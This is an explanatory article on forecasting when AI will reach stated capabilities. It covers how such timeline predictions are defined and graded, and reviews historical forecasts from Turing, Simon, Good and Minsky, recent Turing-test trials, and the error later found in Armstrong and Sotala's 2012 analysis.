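# Predicting when AI will change society, and how such predictions have fared

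## What an AI timeline claims and how it can be checked

An AI timeline is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. It may be a single date or a set of probabilities over many dates. Computer scientists have made such predictions since 1950, and journalists, philosophers, investors and professional forecasters have joined them. The predicted dates range from next year to the next century. One common prediction, which gives no specific year, is that AI with large effects on society will arrive within the lifetimes of our children or grandchildren.

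Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a claim of this kind at a World Economic Forum meeting when he was asked how soon superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) might arrive. According to Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, he loosely estimated that it would come within his children's lifetime and stressed that the remark was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article with pictures of Terminator robots. The NZ Herald interprets "within his children's lifetime" as the next 70 or 80 years and adds that Russell admits he is probably wrong.

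Nobody can settle a claim like that for decades, but people can check how often earlier forecasts of AI, or of some task on the way to it, proved too early, too late or about right. This gives a rough base rate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, because they differ from one another by that much, though the predictions as a group may still be informative. Past forecasts also need careful reading, because two forecasters who each write "AI" and a year have often predicted different things.

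### The events that forecasters date

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach a single milestone, such as beating the world chess champion. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking each about four of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave an even chance that wiring a new house would be feasible for AI within 17 years. They gave the same chance for solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, such as one of those for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize.

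The same survey covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to disregard tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The group's 2016 survey, presented in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same definition, so the answers can be compared across years. HLMI also has an older, much less demanding definition. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that defined it as a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

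Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. There are tighter definitions, but none is generally accepted. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hanna and Bender (2025) object in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that people choose definitions to suit their own economic arrangements.

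It is hard to check whether AGI has arrived because people define it differently. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* adds that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By other definitions, today's systems still fall short.

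The AI Impacts survey also asked about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put this at 2116 and HLMI, which looks almost the same, at 2047. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. Even specialists misread the definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study drafted mostly by language models, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which respondents had been told to disregard. Forecasts also depend heavily on how much of the work the machines must cover. In a 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the median respondent gave 25 years for AI able to do 90% of human tasks and 50 years for 99%.

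Transformative AI is a term defined by effects. Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced it for AI that sets off a transition at least as important as the one that farming or industry once brought. He also gave a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
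- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

AI could qualify without being general at all, if it were strong enough in a few fields that matter.

When "transformative AI" means a change comparable to the industrial revolution, readers tend to picture something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. Other writers use the term for smaller changes, and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* finds it applied to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.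 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice.

The last group of predictions concerns measurable effects on jobs, wages and output. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; organisations put it to use; society measurably changes. They imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. These forecasts can be compatible because they date different moments. Both people could expect a lab to have a system in 2030 that could do most office work, and expect firms to need another fifteen years to test it, buy it and reorganise around it.

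### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest AI timeline is a single year. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report didn't define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and proven forecasters, wrote down a definition before asking its panel for a date. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms an expert in the top tenth at non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. The two dates are 23 years apart, but without the report's definition, nobody can tell how much of that gap is disagreement about timing and how much comes from different meanings of AGI.

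Other forecasters give a range. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. Later in 2026 he said 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. A range shows that a forecaster is uncertain, but not how uncertain. Hassabis may think a later arrival is very unlikely, or only somewhat less likely.

A forecast is easier to grade if it attaches a probability to a deadline. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, raised his estimate of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, Inc. Russia reports. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. Surveys usually report a median date, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, along with dates for other probabilities. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only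 the 2047 date omits the 10% chance they gave to HLMI arriving at least twenty years earlier. HLMI in 2030 would be earlier than their median date but consistent with their forecast.

Other forecasts are conditional, of the form "if A, then B". *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example that human-level AI, if it is cheap to run and easy to copy, will cause mass unemployment. If nobody builds such an AI, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Forecasts that give a date can also depend on conditions. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that halted research for ten years would void their answers, but people would argue over whether a smaller interruption counted as major.

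The prediction "AI by 2045" doesn't specify which AI is meant, or whether it must exist in a laboratory or in workplaces. The word "by" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts observes that one person predicts the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. Armstrong and Sotala reduced 95 published predictions to one year each, so they had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. They used the midpoint of any range, so treating the phrase as a range would make the forecast fifteen years earlier.

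A survey that records only dates can miss differences in what respondents are predicting. AI Impacts cites two AI researchers' answers to an interviewer who asked when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took this to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, whatever its abilities. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

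### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that state probabilities can be graded in two ways. One is calibration, which measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will have occurred. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

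The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, grades each forecast separately. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second again scores 0.25. Someone who knows nothing can therefore score 0.25 every time by always saying 50%.

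Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, average score by stating the true chance of an event. If that chance is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 10%, stating 10% gives an average score of 0.09. Rounding down to "never" is only slightly worse, at 0.10, while hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

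These scores separate good forecasters from poor ones over many questions, but a score on one question reveals little. A single missed median also reveals little, because by definition the event should have an even chance of coming before or after the median date. Ten independent medians that all prove too late are much stronger evidence of bias, since an unbiased forecaster would make that many misses in a row about once in a thousand times. But if the ten milestones come from one survey, and one unexpected advance in method brings them all forward, the respondents have made something closer to one mistake than to ten. The size of a miss matters too, but a grader needs the whole probability curve to judge it. If an event arrives twenty years before its median, the forecast may have given it a 20% chance of coming so soon, or a 1% chance.

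### Why the grades are open to dispute

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to checking a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala recommend turning a loose claim into something checkable before grading it, without using the rewrite to strengthen a favoured argument or weaken a disliked one. For example, to grade a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, the grader must first decide what would count as one. Forecasters can also make their own predictions checkable. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The State of AI Report requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Even so, when Benaich's team graded its ten predictions from the year before, it found two right, three wrong and five partly right, which could be scored as anything from two to seven out of ten depending on how the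 partly right ones are counted.

Even when a prediction is clearly worded, someone has to judge whether its milestone has been reached. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. He had produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and all the main ones were successful, but the Clay Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

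Respondents to the 2023 survey had given such a feat a 50% chance of happening by around 2050. Whether AI has now achieved it depends partly on whether the Clay Institute accepts the proof and partly on how much a human partner may contribute. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. If the proof counts, it came some 24 years before the median date, which is a striking error but only one forecast.

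A third problem is that most forecasts are not yet due. Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined, only 15 had failed by 2012, and nearly all the others were for later years. Sarma and colleagues call the shortage of settled forecasts a central weakness of the field. They say the forecasting site Metaculus has been well calibrated on questions that have closed, but they doubt that skill on short-range questions carries over to unprecedented events.

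Grading forecasts early can also mislead. If a milestone's median forecast date is in the 2040s and it has been reached by 2026, it came early. The first results for such milestones will therefore make the forecasters look too cautious, even if the rest arrive on time or late. Karnofsky's forecast runs to 2036 and may be hard to settle even then because, as Muehlhauser explains, it is about when transformative AI is developed, and effects on the scale of the industrial revolution could come later.

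People remember funny failures and rarely repeat dull forecasts that came out about right, so a collection of famous quotations exaggerates how badly forecasters do. Armstrong and Sotala open their classification of predictions with a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, an aircraft that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." Russell likes to tell the story of Lord Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to release it. A milder bias affects published AI timelines, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and short dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that the bias towards publishing short dates makes the dates in public statements less than a decade too early.

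## The first AI researchers' forecasts, 1950 to 1973

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published a forecast of machine intelligence that included a date, a time limit and a percentage. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) first describes the game with a man and a woman, who answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to prevent one. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

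In 1950, Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning". A machine would meet that standard by fooling three interrogators in ten, while random guessing would be wrong five times in ten. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Checking this second forecast would require opinion polls from around 2000.

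### Grading Turing's forecast

A chatbot called Eugene Goostman may have met Turing's figure in 2014. According to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), it reportedly convinced 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human, though the result is still disputed. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues object that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for the pass mark of his test. They also object that the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges may have excused poor answers. Only the second objection bears on whether Turing's prediction came true.

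Language models provide better evidence. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game with more than 1.5 million players, in which those who chatted with a bot identified it as a bot in only 60% of games. But they talked to one partner at a time, and for two minutes rather than Turing's five. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) dismisses this as success at "a very simple version of the Turing test".

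*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) came closer to the original design. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games, taking turns as interrogator and human contestant. The programs included GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and, for comparison, ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the language models received only some background and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

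| Program | Persona | Interrogators chose the program | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | 79% |

Turing's forecast requires 70% or less in the last column. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it even without a persona, although in those games the undergraduates, taken alone, picked the human slightly more than 70% of the time. ELIZA missed by only seven points, so Turing's figure is not very demanding when an interrogator has five minutes for two conversations. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added fifteen-minute games, in which interrogators judged GPT-5, with the persona, to be the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

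Temtsin and colleagues dispute that any model has passed, because no earlier trial followed Turing's procedure. They ran the game without a time limit and compared it with the man-and-woman version. Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37, so the program failed badly by the comparison Turing proposed. The program was GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than the models that did well in the 2025 trials, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4.5 or its successors would do. The result also has little bearing on Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes of questioning.

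Researchers disagree about what passing the Turing test means. In the five-minute trials, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen suggest the test measures how humanlike a program seems more than how intelligent it is. Gonçalves (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025) accepts that machines now pass but thinks most criticism of the test comes from a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA.

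Turing's date was about 14 years too early if Goostman counts, and about 25 if only the controlled three-player trials count. He also expected a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, to be enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they need about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

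A few people made the best-known forecasts over the next two decades. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy and tracked down many of the originals to read them in context. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956, when the field took shape at the Dartmouth conference, and 1973.

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value", but he didn't say which critics or how many, which makes this forecast harder to grade. His largest claim in the talk was that machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He said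 only that this would happen "in a visible future", which is too vague a date to check.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, thought that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He made this guess on the condition that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in 1994, plus or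 minus ten years.

All of Good's dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. His estimate of the wait also grew. In 1962 he thought the intelligence explosion was 16 years off, and in 1970 he thought the ultraintelligent machine was 24 years off. He deserves some credit for stating his uncertainty, but even his widest range ended too soon.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time, and no machine had done so when he died in 2016. His statement was still not wrong, because he said only that machines "may" do this, and "our lifetime" could include that of the youngest person in the audience. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", with few parts of the intellect beyond machines. If a generation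 is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s and the forecast failed.

### Forecasts that later accounts exaggerate

The most quoted forecast of the period is probably Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence.

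The context weakens Simon's forecast about jobs more than it weakens his claim about what machines would be able to do. Under comparative advantage, people do the work they are relatively best at, even if a machine could do it too. Simon could therefore have believed both that machines would be able to do every job by 1980, which proved wrong, and that people would still hold many of those jobs.

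A quotation attributed to Minsky is much less reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built in California. The article quotes Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and other researchers as saying it would take fifteen. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated the robot for Darrach.

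Muehlhauser found other errors by Darrach, who misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". According to the historian Daniel Crevier, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach wrote that it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

Minsky later said that in 1970 he had shared the "realism" of John McCarthy, a fellow organiser of the Dartmouth conference. He recalled McCarthy's estimate as "from four to four hundred years". The earliest version Muehlhauser found dates from 1977, when a reporter quoted McCarthy as saying "five to 500 years". McCarthy added that the work would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

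McCarthy's 1977 forecast has a range that runs to 2477, so it will be hard to prove wrong. It is also poor evidence of what he thought in the 1960s, because he made it after the field's disappointments. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser guesses that the early McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. Even if we discount the *Life* quotation, the most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky, the one he published in 1967 remains.

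### How many researchers agreed with them

The first known survey on the subject dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level:

- 27% said within 20 years.
- 32% said in 20 to 50 years.
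- 42% said in more than 50 years.

The respondents who said 20 years were wrong. The middle group's forecast period ended in 2022, also without a machine that most people would describe that way. The largest group expected to wait beyond 2022 and has not yet been proved wrong. The famous quotations are therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole expected.

The survey didn't ask how confident people were, and it took place after many researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was. Ten years earlier, more of them might have sided with Simon. But most early AI publications make no prediction about the pace of progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write predictions. Later collections of public predictions contain only five made by the first AI scientists before 1971, so a few confident people have come to represent all the early researchers.

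Some of their colleagues were openly unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described what computers couldn't do. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be programmed to read printed letters faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce replied. "Will I live so long?" He admitted that he was no expert on computers and found the future hard to talk about.

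### Why the optimists expected fast progress

Many early researchers believed that a program could play chess well only by using the general principles behind all intelligent behaviour, which people could then apply elsewhere. On this view, Simon's chess forecast was nearly a forecast of general intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck later remarked that somebody should have thought of all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. Deep Blue eventually beat the world champion largely by searching huge numbers of positions on specialised chips, and it could do nothing except play chess. Simon's date was thirty years too early, but the larger error was the belief that a good chess program would lead to general intelligence.

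Researchers also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to copy the process. Some thought existing computers were nearly powerful enough. At the 1961 panel, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 Samsung phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

The early programs worked on small problems, but larger ones led to a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and ten billion after ten. A method that solves a toy puzzle in seconds may therefore never finish a realistic one. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a program that handles easy cases is already on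 the way to real intelligence. People also make this mistake when forecasting other technologies.

Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, saw the mood change at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When he visited the AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, it seemed to be growing explosively, and he wondered how far off general intelligence could be. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled.

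### What Dreyfus and Shannon saw

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged the optimism of the time in his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that work on games, translation and problem-solving had succeeded quickly with simple cases and then stalled. He thought this was because people think differently from the programs. A good chess player notices which part of the board matters and looks there, rather than going through thousands of moves one at a time. People also use context to understand ambiguous sentences, and see which features of a problem are essential, without following explicit rules. Programs of the time had only rules and search, so he saw no reason to expect that more work of the same kind would produce these abilities.

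*AI prediction case study 2*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, classes Dreyfus's report as non-expert judgement backed by philosophical arguments. Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed by the report, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented what he had written.

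Dreyfus often overreached by writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although other parts of the report make clear that he meant a computer programmed with the explicit rules then in use. Language models run on digital computers and now handle ambiguous sentences well, so the broad claim was wrong. The narrower claim still holds, because nobody wrote the models' abilities in as rules. Muehlhauser also concedes that he can't know whether he would have found the argument convincing in 1965, before he knew how the next fifty years would go.

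Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth conference, had doubts about imitating the brain by computer. At the 1961 panel he agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But the programmer would first need an exact description of the brain, which nobody had, and the imitation might be extremely slow. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, in which single components have no simple function and large groups of them work together.

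That is a fair description of the artificial neural networks behind today's language models, except that they are programs running on fairly conventional hardware. Shannon gave no date for any of this, so we can't compare his accuracy with Simon's. In 1963 he did expect "remarkable advances" in AI programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

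### The funding cuts and the boom of the 1980s

Governments had begun to lose patience by the mid-1960s. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks couldn't do, and funding for neural network research almost disappeared.

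Britain followed in 1973, when a report by the mathematician James Lighthill gave the government grounds to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its AI funding around the same time. Many histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, from 1973. But Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He accepted that basic research had suffered, but said the promise of applications had kept overall funding up.

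That promise came mostly from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow job. The computer maker DEC used an expert system, R1, to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The term "AI winter" comes from this boom. Researchers used it in 1984 on a panel whose chairman, Drew McDermott, feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster.

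Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, though he calls the evidence mixed. The decade is often counted as the second time that AI researchers promised human-level machines and failed to deliver. Even the 1982 *Fortune* article, which opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, went on to describe how hard it was to make very simple programs work. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level, rather than relying on expert systems.

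## Ninety-five public predictions and an error in their analysis

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. They defined predictions broadly enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

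Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, used the 95 predictions to ask whether anyone is good at predicting AI. They needed one year for each prediction, but very few people had named a year and given it a 50% chance, so Armstrong read extracts and chose a "median" year himself. He took the midpoint of a range, and the middle answer when a source reported several experts' opinions. Some people had given a date only for superintelligence, or for an AI somewhat below human level. He kept those dates unchanged because the list had about equal numbers of each.

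The years he ended up with often differed by fifty years between one expert and another, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well. They also tested two popular beliefs about how people choose their dates.

### Predicting AI before one's own death

According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the law in 2007 after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he describes a talk that Maes gave in 1993 about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had found that the date each person predicted matched the year they would turn seventy, but she didn't keep the data. Kelly then collected predictions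 of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. Half of them fell within the predictor's lifetime, but only if everyone is assumed to live to 100.

Kelly's wording requires only that most such predictions fall before the predictor's death, perhaps long before. Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger and more familiar version, in which the dates cluster around the end of the predictor's life. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate a life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, Armstrong's earlier write-up, gives 6 out of 37 (16%) because Sotala had counted each person only once. The weaker version was also poorly supported. When Sotala gave everyone a life expectancy of 80, 31 predictions fell before the expected death and 34 after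 it.

Some predictions would land close to the predictor's death by chance, so 12 out of 55 is hard to interpret alone. Age provides a better check. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would tend to predict it in fifty years and a 70-year-old in ten. AI Impacts calculated the correlation between age and predicted wait in its edited version of the data and got *r* = −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. It may still hold for mind uploading, which could save the predictor's life more directly. AI Impacts also counts the result as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence predicted dates for AI.

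### Always twenty years away

The other popular belief is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead. Such a prediction makes the predictor's work sound relevant, but nobody can prove it false until late in the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they took to be from experts (34%) were for AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the 33 they took to be from non-experts (39%).

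They called the experts' figure weak evidence of a preference for that distance. They were more troubled by the similarity between the two groups, because it suggested that experts and laypeople arrive at their dates by the same mental habits.

The choice of range makes the preference look somewhat stronger than it is. Armstrong started with a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, which didn't fit the data well, and then noticed that 15 to 25 years would. A range picked after seeing the data usually contains more predictions than one picked beforehand.

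Predicting year after year that AI is the same number of years away can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year has a median date about 23 years away. If ten years pass without AI and their estimate hasn't changed, their median date is again about 23 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed.

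### The misread column

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered that the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. She noticed that the spreadsheet Armstrong and Sotala had published didn't record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently misread a column about method. The column recorded how each person had reached a date, with labels such as "outside view", "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts.

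Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with Grace. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post on his site, Sotala says that he had coded the data and that the mistake came from a misunderstanding about what the codes meant. He was embarrassed, but pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

Because of the mistake, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and two others were counted as experts when they gave reasons and as non-experts when they did not. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Shakey, was counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was counted as a non-expert. Grace saw only about ten obviously misclassified entries among the 95, though she considered another 30 doubtful for other reasons. She concluded that the result provides little information about experts.

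Armstrong and Sotala had in effect compared dates that came with an argument and dates that came without one, and even that division was unclear. Grace isn't surprised that the two sets look alike, since Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the field of the person who made them, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

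| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
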